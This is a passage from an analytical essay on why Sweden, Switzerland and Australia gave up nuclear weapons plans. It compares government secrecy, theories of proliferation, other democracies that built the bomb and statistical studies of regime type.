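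The next day, the defence minister, Anders Thunborg, called reports that Sweden possessed nuclear weapons "utterly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report*. His denial did not address Larsson's main charge, that the government and the military had carried out secret research in defiance of parliament. Thunborg appointed Olof Forssberg, the defence ministry's senior legal expert, to investigate.

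FOA confirmed that it had set off ten explosions involving plutonium in 1972, two years after Sweden ratified the NPT. It said the experiments were part of government-approved protection research and tested how conventional explosives affect plutonium, without a nuclear detonation. FOA was closing down its plutonium work at about that time.

Ny Teknik also reported that Sweden had planned to make ten bombs a year. Planners had considered similar rates, but only as assumptions in studies. FOA's 1948 study discussed five to ten bombs a year, and in 1957 FOA studied an annual output of 40 or 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about six or thirteen bombs.

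Forssberg, who had full access to FOA's archive, reported in 1987 that FOA had kept within the government's rules and that the government had kept parliament informed. In his view, parliament's 1958 ban covered only research aimed directly at weapons design. FOA's work was labelled protection research. Its main purpose was to learn about tactics and protection, but he acknowledged "an important secondary motive" until 1968, which was to preserve Sweden's freedom to make its own weapons.

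Jonter agrees with Forssberg that Larsson overstated his case. Parliament had not forbidden every preparation, FOA had not used weapons-grade plutonium, and the military had not taken control of the civilian programme. But he concludes that FOA exceeded the limits at least a couple of times between 1958 and 1962. He points out that Forssberg did not discuss the wording of the 1960 ban in detail.

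Forssberg and Jonter also disagree about why the ban disappeared. Forssberg suggested that it had been stricter than parliament's 1958 decision, so the government could drop it without going beyond what parliament had approved. Jonter replied that if the 1958 decision had already allowed the banned research, the Social Democratic committee and the defence minister would have had no reason to call for broader rules. It is therefore more likely that the government feared parliament would refuse.

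Jonter has the better case on 1960, because the government had issued a written ban on economic studies for manufacture and AE finished one for FOA a few weeks later. Forssberg was also judging the ministry he worked for. The inspectorate that paid for Jonter's report wanted to show that Swedish weapons research had ended, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate earlier breaches. Still, the distinction between protection and design was unclear enough for informed people to disagree. Anders Fröman, a former FOA researcher who helped Jonter get files declassified, rejected some of his conclusions, especially about protection research.

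For years, outsiders could not check either side's claims properly. The documents behind Forssberg's report remained secret until May 1995.

### What Swiss voters did not know

The Swiss government appointed its study commission for nuclear energy on 8 June 1946 and asked parliament to support nuclear research. Karl Kobelt, the army minister, stressed the military importance of the subject but told parliament that Switzerland was not planning to acquire nuclear weapons. This was misleading, because the commission already had confidential guidelines to work towards a Swiss bomb. Stussi-Lauterburg calls Kobelt's statement "a rather liberal interpretation" of those guidelines. He thinks foreign pressure would have made the plan impossible if Kobelt had been open about it.

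In March 1957 Switzerland's chief of the general staff forbade members of his new secret nuclear weapons study group to discuss its work with anyone he had not authorised. Nine people knew about it at first, including leading figures in the civilian nuclear programme: the government's delegate for nuclear energy, his deputy and the director of Reaktor AG, a nuclear company.

Swiss voters knew the government's general position from its 1958 statement, but much less about what the army was considering. *Swiss planned A-bomb* (Capella, 1995) reports that in 1963 the army's chief of staff secretly recommended more than 500 nuclear warheads. One option included 30 one-megaton bombs for retaliation against "demographic" targets, which presumably meant cities. Each bomb would have been more than sixty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and far more powerful than the battlefield weapons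 voters had heard about.

Capella relied on extracts in the Swiss press and does not say whether the recommendation came before or after the vote of May 1963. A year later, the general staff said it needed only 50 aircraft bombs, so the larger figures may have been planners' options rather than a firm programme. But they show how far the internal discussion had diverged from the public one.

According to Stussi-Lauterburg, intensive planning began after voters rejected the ban in April 1962. It therefore overlapped with the campaign over whether citizens should decide on nuclear weapons. The government cited the need for secrecy as a reason not to give them that power. The planning led to the production study of November 1963. The United States apparently heard about the study while the Swiss were still preparing it, so some American officials seem to have known more about the plans than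 Swiss voters did.

Paul Schmid, one of the experts involved, objected to the concealment. In May 1964 the chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, told the defence minister that Schmid found it against his character to lie constantly about the purpose of the studies. Annasohn agreed with him that the work should be public, since studying the weapon did not commit Switzerland to acquiring it. The government did not act on their suggestion.

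By then the secrecy was failing. In December 1964 a member of parliament, Helmut Hubacher, asked whether anyone in the military department was working on the manufacture or testing of nuclear weapons in Switzerland, and who belonged to the group. Stussi-Lauterburg takes the question as a sign that Hubacher was well informed.

Some information was public but had little effect. In September 1958 Alfred Schaller, another member of parliament, wrote in the magazine Schweizer Illustrierte about the state's stock of natural uranium, some of it at the Wimmis powder factory. Officials kept marking documents about the uranium as secret. In August 1981 the government formally decided to end the secrecy, apparently unaware that a magazine had published the main facts 23 years earlier. Access to a fact helps voters and parliaments only if somebody notices it and understands why it matters.

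The classified files that Capella described became public in April 1995, more than thirty years after the votes.

### Australian secrecy

Australians outside the government learned of its attempts to obtain nuclear weapons only decades later. Walsh based his 1997 history on newly declassified papers from the national archive and documents released by the foreign ministry. It appeared 39 years after Menzies raised the subject with Macmillan and 36 years after the Australian cabinet asked Britain to promise weapons on demand. Walsh describes the 1961 request as a proposal for a secret agreement. If Britain had accepted it, Australia could have gained a claim on British bombs without its voters knowing.

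Secrecy also limited control within the government. Menzies could forbid his officers' private contacts with the British in 1958 only because he had learned of them.

The American Congress affected the Australian request in 1958 more than any other legislature did, delaying discussion of it without voting on it. Congress was revising the McMahon Act, which restricted the sharing of nuclear information with allies, and Britain needed it to relax the law. In February Macmillan wanted to postpone any transfer to Australia until Congress had finished, because he feared that news of British-Australian cooperation might persuade it not to make the changes. Congress passed them in early July, and Menzies raised the subject with a British minister the following month.

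A decade later, Gorton's cabinet knew how much plutonium the reactor at Jervis Bay could produce, but the Australian public knew of it only as a power station.

### Which stages elected bodies could see

The table compares what parliaments and voters knew with what they could decide.

| Stage | Sweden | Switzerland | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Parliament funded it; its defence committee could see secret information | Parliament funded nuclear research, but in 1946 heard that no weapon was planned | The cabinet knew of the main studies; parliament had no vote on them |
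| Industrial preparation | Parliament knew of the civilian plants and approved the 1966 budget without the weapons preparations | The cabinet refused most of the money in 1964, before parliament could vote on it | The public knew of a power station; the cabinet knew it could produce plutonium |
| Production, never reached | Would have needed parliament's approval | Would have needed parliament's approval | Would have needed public money, but not necessarily an open vote on the weapon |

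Sweden was the only one of the three countries where elected representatives had real knowledge of the research, and even there only a few did. Once industrial preparation began, elected bodies usually knew about the plants but not always about the military reasons for them.

Defenders of the democratic explanation can reply that the secret work stayed small because producing weapons would have needed large sums of public money. FOA's research used less than a kilogram of plutonium, while the planned Swedish force would have needed hundreds of kilograms. A government can hide a few scientists in a research budget much more easily than a reactor, a separation plant and several hundred workers. But large spending does not always expose a weapons programme. British ministers paid for Britain's first bomb without a parliamentary debate on whether to build it.

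The reply is strongest for Sweden, where the officers could not prepare the programme without asking for money. But they had to ask openly partly because the plan to use civilian reactors had failed. If the Marviken reactor had run on natural uranium, parliament would already have paid for much of the weapons programme as an energy project.

Swiss planners also needed public money, and Stussi-Lauterburg notes that after the Mirage affair it became increasingly unclear how they could get parliament to approve it. But in December 1961 officials already expected a Mirage overrun large enough to pay for almost five years of the uranium programme, and ministers waited more than two years before asking parliament for more money. The rule that money for nuclear arms had to appear separately in the budget was therefore probably a better safeguard than their cost.

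The reply is much weaker for Australia. Buying finished bombs would have required no reactor or separation plant. The Jervis Bay reactor did need a lot of public money, but the government could justify the spending as a way to generate electricity. The Treasury objected to the cost of that electricity, and its objection did not depend on whether parliament knew that the reactor might also serve a weapons programme.

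## Domestic pressure or foreign protection as the explanation

Parliaments and voters knew too little to stop much of the secret work, but ministers in each country still turned down the money or the reactor that a bomb would have needed. Researchers disagree about why governments make such decisions. Some point to the dangers a country faces and the allies that might defend it, and others to domestic politics or changing ideas of how a respectable state behaves.

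### Threats, allies and American pressure

The political scientist Scott Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, sorted the explanations into three models, based on security, domestic politics and norms. In the security model, a state that faces a serious military threat it cannot meet in any other way builds nuclear weapons if it is strong, or looks for an ally that has them if it is weak. Governments hold back when the threat fades or when they find an ally whose promise of protection they believe. Each state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but it expects its neighbours to build weapons if it does, so it joins the NPT and agrees to abstain as long as they do.

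T. V. Paul applied a version of this model to all three countries in *Power versus Prudence* (2000). He argues that in regions where war is unlikely, a bomb can make its owner less safe because it alarms the neighbours and the great powers, so a prudent government gives it up. In regions with long-running conflicts, governments want the weapon unless an ally protects them.

Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, add the calculations of the country's enemies. They argue that a state acquires the bomb only if it meets two conditions:

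- Willingness: the security benefit of the bomb is greater than the cost of the programme.
- Opportunity: a preventive attack would cost the state's enemies more than letting it have the bomb.

The benefit of a bomb grows with the threat a country faces, and shrinks if the country has strong conventional forces or a reliable ally. A weak country without allies therefore needs a bomb more than a strong country does, but its enemies can also attack it more easily before it finishes building one.

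Debs and Monteiro discuss Sweden in a chapter on "loose allies", together with China, Israel, India, South Africa, North Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan. Of these eight, only Sweden and Taiwan never built a bomb. These selected cases are not a fair sample, but they suggest that a loosely committed protector is often not enough to stop a country from building one.

A protector can also threaten to leave. In a 2015 study of West Germany, Gene Gerzhoy argued that American leaders made the government give up its nuclear ambitions by threatening to withdraw the military protection it depended on. Nicholas Miller argues that economic sanctions are more effective than they look, because countries that depend on the United States usually give way before it imposes any. American laws made the threat of sanctions more credible in the later 1970s, after most of the important decisions in Sweden, Switzerland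 and Australia.

### Politics, trade and norms

In Sagan's domestic politics model, three groups often want a bomb: the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the armed forces, and politicians whose party or voters favour it. In Australia, these were Baxter's commission, Scherger's air force and the Democratic Labor Party. According to Sagan, such groups use foreign threats as opportunities to promote a project they already want. In his model, a state holds back when these groups lose control of the decision.

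His main example is India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974, ten years after China. If fear of China had driven the decision, Indian leaders should have started a crash programme or steadily sought a guarantee from a nuclear power, and they did neither. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided to test with a small circle of advisers and scientists when her popularity was very low. Her defence minister reportedly learned of the test ten days beforehand. Public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test.

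In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen argues that leaders' nuclear choices depend on how they stay in power. Leaders whose supporters profit from foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it could limit their access to foreign markets and credit. Leaders who rely on protected industries and the military have less to lose. Solingen developed the argument from East Asia and the Middle East, so Sweden, Switzerland and Australia test whether it applies elsewhere.

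Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) describes three ways a norm against nuclear weapons can influence a government. The government may come to believe that the weapons are useless or wrong, it may conform without changing its mind because it fears isolation, or it may copy countries it admires. If her account is right, restraint should have grown as the norm spread, from the Irish resolution of 1961 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

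All these explanations are easy to fit to the facts afterwards. Sagan complains that scholars see a government give up the bomb and then look for the fall in danger that "must" have caused it. He admits that his own domestic model has a similar weakness, because nobody has worked out when the groups that want a bomb will win. A fairer test is to check what each explanation predicts about timing, and to judge danger by events other than the government's own nuclear decisions, such as the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

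### What the United States was prepared to do for Sweden

Sweden is the hardest country to classify in such a test because it had no treaty with a protector. The best evidence of American intentions is the National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)*, a 1960 policy paper. If the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States was to "be prepared to come to the assistance of Sweden" as part of a NATO or United Nations response.

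This was weaker than the policy for Denmark and Norway, which were NATO members. American officials were to carry out the United States' commitments to them. In a general war, the United States would help Sweden resist only so far as this did not harm American obligations to NATO. The National Security Council considered Swedish membership of NATO unnecessary for Western defence. The published text does not mention using nuclear weapons on Sweden's behalf, but the State Department withheld five lines immediately after the paragraph on Swedish defence.

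Jonter found no evidence that the Americans told the Swedish government of this intention. But OSW's *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026) states that Sweden secretly received American assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear guarantees. Bergenäs, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, mentions analysts who suggest that the two countries made a deal. Jonter's finding deserves more weight because he worked from the archives and OSW cites no document, though an assurance given in conversation might have left no record.

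Swedish officers seem to have concluded on their own that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. According to Jonter, they inferred this from a change in American attitudes. He thinks this belief made it easier for them, and for the Conservatives, to give up the bomb.

The expectation of Western help was much older than that. In February 1949 Erlander told parliament that Sweden should be so well defended that anyone who attacked it would turn its territory into a staging area for the other bloc. Swedlund's 1954 plan, which called for nuclear weapons, also assumed that Sweden could not resist a great power for long without foreign help. The secret version warned that direct help, apart from bombing, would not arrive until long after the war had begun.

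Swedlund could therefore expect to be rescued and still want the bomb, because a small country that has to hold out for months until help arrives has a use for tactical nuclear weapons. His successors presumably reached a different conclusion because they held a more specific belief, that American nuclear weapons would serve the same purpose as Swedish ones.

### Missiles as leverage

The 1960 paper also allowed the United States to sell Sweden modern weapons systems, or licences to make them there, once NATO allies had received an offer, though it ruled out free military aid. In the same paragraph, the National Security Council told officials not to provide nuclear warheads and to discourage Sweden from making its own.

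Sweden had been moving closer to the American military since the mid-1950s, and eventually got permission to buy and manufacture American missiles. Jonter argues that this dependence gave American leaders leverage. The sales could influence Swedish officers by improving the conventional forces that a bomb would have competed with for money, and by giving the officers something to lose if Sweden defied American wishes.

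The 1960 paper contains no plan to cut off missiles if Sweden went ahead with a bomb. It favours a well-armed Sweden, with early-warning and air-control systems that would work alongside those of its NATO neighbours, so a cut-off would have harmed the United States too. It also identifies a possible advantage in a Swedish bomb, which might encourage Denmark and Norway to accept the nuclear warheads they had been refusing. Swedish officers may have felt pressure without hearing a threat, but this is an inference from their dependence.

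Trade gave the United States less leverage over Sweden. The paper recorded that exports made up 20 to 25 per cent of each Scandinavian economy, but that only 8 per cent of those exports went to the United States. Missiles and cheap reactor fuel were probably more useful for persuading Sweden than any threat to its trade.

### The dates compared

The table sets out when each explanation leads us to expect restraint, and how well that matches events.

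| Explanation | Expected timing of restraint | Sweden | Switzerland | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside threat | When danger falls | Poor: military support weakened in 1961, during the Berlin crisis | Mixed: ministers refused money in 1964 as tension eased, but planning had just peaked | Mixed: interest rose after China's 1964 test, but the first requests came in safer years |
| Allied protection | When protection becomes more reliable | Fair: officers came to believe in an American umbrella in the 1960s | Poor: NATO members lay on three sides from 1955, before planning peaked | Mixed: doubts about allies fit the peak of 1969, but not the signature of 1970 |
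| American coercion | After a threat to withdraw protection or supplies | Fair: leverage grew from the late 1950s, but no known threat came before the 1966 refusal | Poor for 1964; possible for the 1977 ratification | Poor: accounts of American pressure in 1970 conflict |
| Domestic politics | When opponents control money or office | Good: the party split in 1956 and the government refused funds in 1966 | Good: the Mirage affair broke six weeks before the 1964 refusal | Good: policy changed with the leaders of 1971 and 1972 |
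| Trading interests | Early and steadily in open economies | Poor: Sweden was an open economy throughout | Poor: so was Switzerland | Fair: Gorton combined nuclear plans with economic nationalism |
| Norms | As the treaty gains support | Mixed: Sweden helped to write the treaty, but refused the money first | Good for the 1969 signature, poor for 1964 | Good for 1970, when officials feared isolation |

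The level of danger in Europe poorly explains when Sweden turned away from the bomb. The air force was already questioning the bomb's cost in the spring of 1961. That August, East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and in October American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the border there. If officers had been responding to the danger, they should have wanted the bomb more.

Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968, and Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August. Sweden still ratified the treaty, and it did not wait for West Germany, which signed in November 1969 and ratified in 1975.

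The security model fits the Swiss treaty decisions much better. Switzerland, whose planners feared a West German bomb, signed one day before West Germany and ratified almost two years after it, as would be expected of a government whose restraint depended on its neighbours'. But the Swiss cabinet's refusal in June 1964 came long before West Germany had made any commitment under the treaty.

Geography is less helpful in explaining why Switzerland gave up its programme. France, West Germany and Italy belonged to NATO, and Austria was neutral. An invader from the east would have had to cross Austria or fight NATO first, so Switzerland had some protection without asking for it. Yet the army began its secret study group in 1957, two years after West Germany joined NATO, and asked for 50 bombs in 1964. France's departure from NATO's military command in 1966 weakened the alliance around Switzerland,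 but the Swiss government did not revive the programme.

Australia had the ANZUS treaty with the United States and New Zealand from 1951. The treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. Because it was in force throughout, it cannot by itself explain why policy kept changing, though Australians' confidence in it did vary. Walsh's observation that Australia tried hardest to buy the bomb when the country was safest is true of the approaches to Britain between 1956 and 1961, but it is a poorer fit for the later plan to build one.

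The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, links that plan to Gorton's nationalism, China's first nuclear test, Britain's 1968 announcement that it would withdraw from bases east of Suez, and the American defeat in Vietnam. The defeat came after McMahon suspended the reactor in 1971, so it cannot have contributed to the plan. But President Nixon had said on Guam in July 1969 that Asian allies should take more responsibility for their own defence, and this could have had the effect attributed to the defeat. Gorton's government considered the Jervis Bay reactor the following month.

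On this evidence, weaker protection made Australian leaders more interested in a bomb, as Debs and Monteiro would expect. Weaker protection does not explain why Australia signed the treaty only seven months after Nixon's statement, or why it ratified the treaty three years after that. Whitlam did not wait for Japan or Indonesia, which ratified in 1976 and 1979, although the Department of External Affairs had once recommended the treaty as a way to restrain Indonesia.

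The cost of the reactor's electricity is a simpler explanation for McMahon's decision than a declining threat from China, which a defender of the security model could cite. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger secretly visited Beijing in July 1971, a month before McMahon ordered the review that ended the reactor. But McMahon was slow to change his view of China, and that July he attacked Whitlam for going there.

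### Affordable restraint

The evidence best fits an explanation that combines foreign protection and domestic politics. Protection, or the expectation of it, made it feasible for these countries to do without the bomb, and domestic politics decided whether and when they did. Swedish officers would hardly have left the decision to the politicians in 1965 if they had believed that nobody would come to help them. Plimsoll could tell Australian officials to rely on the United States because the two countries were allies. But protection changed slowly, if at all, while each government decided against the bomb soon after an event at home, such as the Mirage affair or a change of prime minister.

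*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* takes the opposite view, that domestic politics and norms matter but depend on underlying security. It warns the United States not to count on democratic institutions to keep threatened allies from seeking nuclear weapons. That warning is reasonable, and the three countries do not contradict it, because none of them faced a nuclear-armed neighbour with no prospect of help.

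However, the interests of people inside a government can also affect how safe they judge their country to be. As far as the records show, nobody promised Swedish officers a nuclear umbrella, but they came to believe in one around the time that the air force wanted to save its money for aircraft. Jasper's account of changing Swiss ideas about neutrality also suggests this.

Explaining these decisions by foreign protection risks circular reasoning, because one can always say afterwards that a country that gave up the bomb was safe enough to do so. The explanation therefore needs evidence from the time that decision-makers expected help. Such evidence exists for Sweden, in Erlander's 1949 speech and Swedlund's 1954 plan, and for Australia, in its treaty. The Swiss evidence is mostly geographical. Officially the Swiss army prepared to defend a neutral country alone, and its leaders may have given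 less thought to NATO's protection than later writers do.

New documents could prove the argument wrong. For Sweden, the most damaging evidence would be a record that the United States promised Erlander nuclear protection before the autumn of 1965, and that he or Andersson refused the military's request because of it. The party split would then explain little about the timing. A Swiss cabinet note from June 1964 showing that ministers turned down the research money because of American threats would also undermine the argument, as would proof that McMahon suspended the Australian reactor in return for an American assurance.

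Other findings would count against the role of protection. If minutes from 1965 showed that Swedish commanders and ministers expected no Western help and gave up the nuclear option anyway, then domestic politics would have been enough on its own. Such discoveries are possible because, as Jonter points out in *Explaining Nuclear Forbearance*, many earlier explanations of the Swedish case relied heavily on published works in English, and the archives opened only later.

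### Sweden since joining NATO

Sweden gained its first formal American guarantee when it joined NATO in 2024. Almost at once, Europeans began to doubt how much such guarantees were worth. Brodén and colleagues note that by 2025, political leaders in Europe were reconsidering American commitments within and beyond the alliance.

If foreign protection is what allows a country to go without nuclear weapons, such doubts should reopen the question of building a national bomb. If domestic politics decides the outcome, reopening the question should not be enough to produce a bomb. A worried government would also probably look for another protector first, since that is cheaper than building a weapon.

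In the *Spectator* in early 2025, Wennstrom argued that Sweden should revive its abandoned nuclear weapons plans because nationalist parties might come to power in Britain, France or Germany and make those countries' protection unreliable. He rejected the defence analyst David Carlqvist's proposal for a "nuclear union", in which the Nordic countries would share an arsenal. That October, the Swedish defence chief, Michael Claesson, denied rumours of a revived programme. *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program* (Allen, 2025) quotes him as saying there was "no plan to restart that right now".

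The debate intensified on 10 January 2026, when the newspaper Dagens Nyheter published an article calling for a discussion of Swedish nuclear weapons. According to OSW, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson confirmed later that month that Sweden was talking to France and Britain about extending their nuclear umbrellas. In February Claesson suggested that Europe should consider developing its own deterrent so that it would depend less on the United States. The defence minister, Pål Jonson, then said that Sweden should allow nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime, but did not say which country's.

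In a January 2026 Novus poll, 68 per cent of respondents opposed Swedish nuclear weapons and 17 per cent supported them, almost exactly the same result as in the 1965 national poll. Sweden was neutral in 1965 and has since joined an alliance, so the level of opposition does not seem to depend much on whether the country has a formal protector.

Public opinion has not stopped ministers from relying on other countries' weapons. In the same survey, 55 per cent opposed American nuclear weapons in Sweden and 41 per cent supported them, yet Jonson spoke in favour of wartime deployment the following month. OSW expected Sweden to stay committed to NATO's deterrent and to the talks with Paris and London even if the left won the September 2026 election.

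Cole described Sweden's original decision as more of a moratorium than a permanent ban, and warned that the important question was which circumstances might reverse it. Sweden's current situation is an easy test for domestic restraint, because the American guarantee still stands and the country has no enrichment plant. A harder test would come if the United States withdrew its protection and no European country offered its own.

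### Australia's reliance on the United States

Australians have also begun to discuss nuclear weapons again. In 2019 the strategist Hugh White asked whether Australia would need its own if it could no longer depend on the United States, but he did not recommend them. The government has shown no interest. In March 2026 the foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the Senate that Australia did not seek to be nuclear armed.

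Australia's official policy still rests on American protection. *Australia's Secret Embrace of U.S. Nuclear Planning*, a Declassified Australia article by a writer who works for an anti-nuclear campaign, traces the formal policy to a 1994 defence white paper and says the United States has never made its promise of nuclear protection official. In its 2026 defence strategy, the government warned of a new nuclear arms race and called American deterrence the best protection against it.

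The Lowy Institute names four conditions that brought Australia close to a nuclear option: a security motive, enough technology and industry, a committed political leader, and support within the bureaucracy. It considers only one present today, presumably the security motive. It also warns that worsening dangers, a change in domestic politics and a determined leader could together undo a policy that looks settled, much as they did under Gorton.

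People who doubt American protection do not always support building a bomb. Gareth Evans, a former Labor foreign minister who helped draft the 1994 white paper, told Declassified Australia that the United States was "highly unlikely to sacrifice San Francisco for Sydney", yet he has spent much of his career since that paper working for nuclear disarmament.

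## Democracies that built the bomb, and what the statistics show

Of the nine countries that Asterisk lists as having nuclear weapons today, five were democracies when they built them: the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel. All five had cabinets, legislatures and rival parties, so veto points alone cannot explain why Sweden, Switzerland and Australia stopped. The United States built its bomb in wartime, when few members of Congress knew about the project they were funding. The other four made their main decisions in peacetime, which makes them better comparisons.

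### Britain: a committee of six

*Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) dates British work on the bomb from October 1941, a month after Winston Churchill and the chiefs of staff gave it priority. The British later joined the American project, but in 1946 Congress ended most of the cooperation. Clement Attlee's Labour government then had to decide whether to continue alone.

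In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, told a cabinet committee that Britain could not afford a plant to enrich uranium. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, answered that Britain had to have its own bomb whatever it cost. On 8 January 1947 Attlee took the question of whether to build the bomb to a new committee of six ministers that did not include Dalton or Cripps. The committee approved the bomb at its only meeting.

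The full British cabinet did not debate the decision to build the bomb. Parliament learned of it in May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned atomic weapons in a short answer to a question. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

The Treasury could have blocked the bomb in Britain, as it could in Australia. But Attlee could choose which ministers decided, and he chose ones who agreed with him. He would probably have won an open vote too, since the Conservatives also wanted the bomb. Secrecy mainly spared him an argument within his own party like the one Erlander faced nine years later.

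That argument came in 1960, when Labour's annual conference voted for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. The party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, rejected the result, and the conference reversed it in 1961. Labour had been in opposition since 1951, so the vote could not have changed government policy. The vote also came eight years after Britain's first nuclear test. The Swedish women's federation had announced its opposition in 1956, when its party was in power and Sweden had no bomb.

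### France: delay that helped the bomb

French governments postponed the decision for years, as Swedish ones did. The Fourth Republic (1946 to 1958) had more than twenty governments, and most prime ministers had little to gain from raising a question that could divide their coalitions.

France differed in that its parliament had already funded plutonium production. In 1952 it approved a five-year plan for reactors and a plutonium separation plant at Marcoule, in southern France, officially as part of a civilian programme. The Communists proposed an amendment to prohibit military use, but the other parties defeated it. The Communists had won the most votes in the 1951 election, but the other parties had kept them out of government since 1947, so France's large, organised opposition to the bomb had almost no means of stopping it.

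Jo and Gartzke date the French weapons programme from 26 December 1954, when they say Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France authorised it. Historians disagree about whether he did. His government fell six weeks later, and in April 1955 his successor, Edgar Faure, said publicly that France would not make nuclear weapons. The next month, ministers secretly agreed to give the atomic energy commission defence money. The commission could continue its work whichever government was in office. In April 1958, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test in early 1960.

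Waiting weakened the Swedish option, but in France each year of it brought more plutonium.

Parliament got a clearer choice only in late 1960, after France had tested its bomb, when the government asked for money to build a nuclear force. Prime Minister Michel Debré used article 49.3 of the new constitution at all three readings. Under that article, a bill passes without a vote unless a majority of all deputies votes to bring down the government. Just over 200 deputies supported each motion against him, short of the 277 they needed. A deputy who disliked the nuclear force could block it only by removing the government during the Algerian war.

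### India stopped once and then went ahead

After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorised a project to prepare an underground nuclear explosion. He died in January 1966, and Indira Gandhi cancelled the project that year. According to Jo and Gartzke, a group of scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre kept working on explosives from 1967 to 1971 without government authorisation. Gandhi approved a new project in 1972, and India exploded a device two years later.

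An observer in 1970 could reasonably have listed India as a democracy that had given up the bomb. It had a stronger reputation for disarmament than Sweden, and *Why Do States Build* describes how it went from championing disarmament to testing a nuclear device within a decade. India's diplomacy constrained its leaders less than Swedish diplomacy seems to have constrained Erlander's government. One practical reason is that India already had a reactor and a plant for separating plutonium, so its scientists could preserve the option of building a bomb without asking parliament for a new factory.

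In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang argues that a threatened country without a protector will hedge rather than pursue the weapon as long as its leaders disagree about wanting it. That fits India between 1966 and 1972. If so, a country can move quickly from hedging to a weapons programme if its leaders come to agree.

### Israel hid the project

Jo and Gartzke date the Israeli programme from 1955, when a defence ministry division recruited scientists for what the historian Avner Cohen calls a "most secret national project". They admit that the evidence is circumstantial. David Ben-Gurion, who was prime minister and defence minister for most of the next eight years, controlled the project closely. France supplied the reactor at Dimona, and private donors abroad paid part of the cost, which weakened parliament's control over the budget. In December 1960 Ben-Gurion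 told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful purposes.

Israel also faced a more direct threat than the other democracies discussed here. Its neighbours did not accept its existence, and no ally had promised by treaty to defend it. Parliament might well have supported the project if it had known everything. Secrecy protected the project from foreign pressure at least as much as from Israeli voters.

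### What happens when democracies are compared with everyone else

Seven countries is a small sample, so researchers have tried to test the effect of democracy on a much larger one. Most of their studies treat each "country-year" as one observation, so Sweden in 1957 and Sweden in 1958 count separately. The researchers record whether the country was seeking nuclear weapons that year, then look for characteristics associated with a higher rate of seeking them.

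*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) introduced a data set that divides the path to the bomb into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing weapons and acquiring them. Its hazard models estimate how likely a country is to enter a stage in a given year if it has not already done so. Countries were more likely to move towards the bomb if they were economically developed, faced outside threats, lacked a great power's security guarantee and traded little. Democracy had no clear effect on whether countries explored the option or pursued weapons.

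In a 2007 article, Jo and Gartzke also found that democracy made a negligible difference. They tried to separate willingness from ability by counting how many of seven resources each country had, including uranium deposits, nuclear engineers and electricity production. This index covers 192 countries and 8,278 country-years.

In *Making it Personal* (2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, Way and Weeks argue that such studies compared the wrong groups. Using data from 1946 to 2009, they separate personalist dictatorships, in which one leader controls appointments, the security forces and policy, from other autocracies, such as those run by a party or a military junta. Stalin's Soviet Union and Gaddafi's Libya are in the personalist group.

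By Singh and Way's dates, personalist regimes spent 7 per cent of their years pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 2.1 per cent for all other regimes. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7 per cent. Way and Weeks found that personalist regimes started programmes at 2.4 to 3.2 times the rate of other regimes, depending on which dates they used and which other variables they included.

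These estimates rest on only 17 programme starts by Singh and Way's dates and 15 by Jo and Gartzke's. The simplest model using Singh and Way's dates gives a ratio of 2.49, where 1 means no difference. The published standard error implies a 95 per cent range from slightly below 1 to almost 7. The finding is more convincing than that range suggests, because it held when Way and Weeks changed the dates and controls. It also held in a related model of years spent pursuing weapons when they removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

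Way and Weeks report, only in a note to a table, that autocracies without a personalist leader did not differ significantly from democracies. This comparison is more useful for understanding the three democracies that stopped. Using Singh and Way's dates, the estimated odds that these autocracies would pursue weapons in a given year were about one and a half times those of democracies, but the published figures are consistent with anything from roughly half to five times. The data are too limited to rule out a fairly large restraining effect of democracy, or a modest effect in the other direction.

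The results give some support to the idea that veto points matter, since personalist dictators face the fewest. A party committee or a junta can also restrain a leader, which would explain why democracy itself makes no visible difference. But Way and Weeks argue that personalist dictators also want the bomb more, because it protects them from foreign intervention without a strong army that might overthrow them. The statistics cannot separate the effect of weak constraints from that of stronger motives.

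Democracy can also push leaders towards the bomb. Way and Weeks cite Matthew Kroenig, who found a positive relationship between democracy and proliferation and suggested that elected leaders may give in to groups that want nuclear weapons. The Malmö surveys of 1959 show that such pressure was possible in Sweden too.

### The choice of control variables

Researchers usually control for other differences between countries, such as whether they have allies. This can hide part of the effect they want to measure. Suppose democracies find it easier to get a reliable American security guarantee and therefore have less need of a bomb. A model that compares only countries with similar alliances will leave out that effect of democracy.

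Way and Weeks make this argument about dictatorships. In their main models, they measure danger by the number of countries a state borders, because a regime can hardly change its geography. The same problem could explain some of the earlier findings that democracy does not matter, though nobody can tell how much without rerunning the models.

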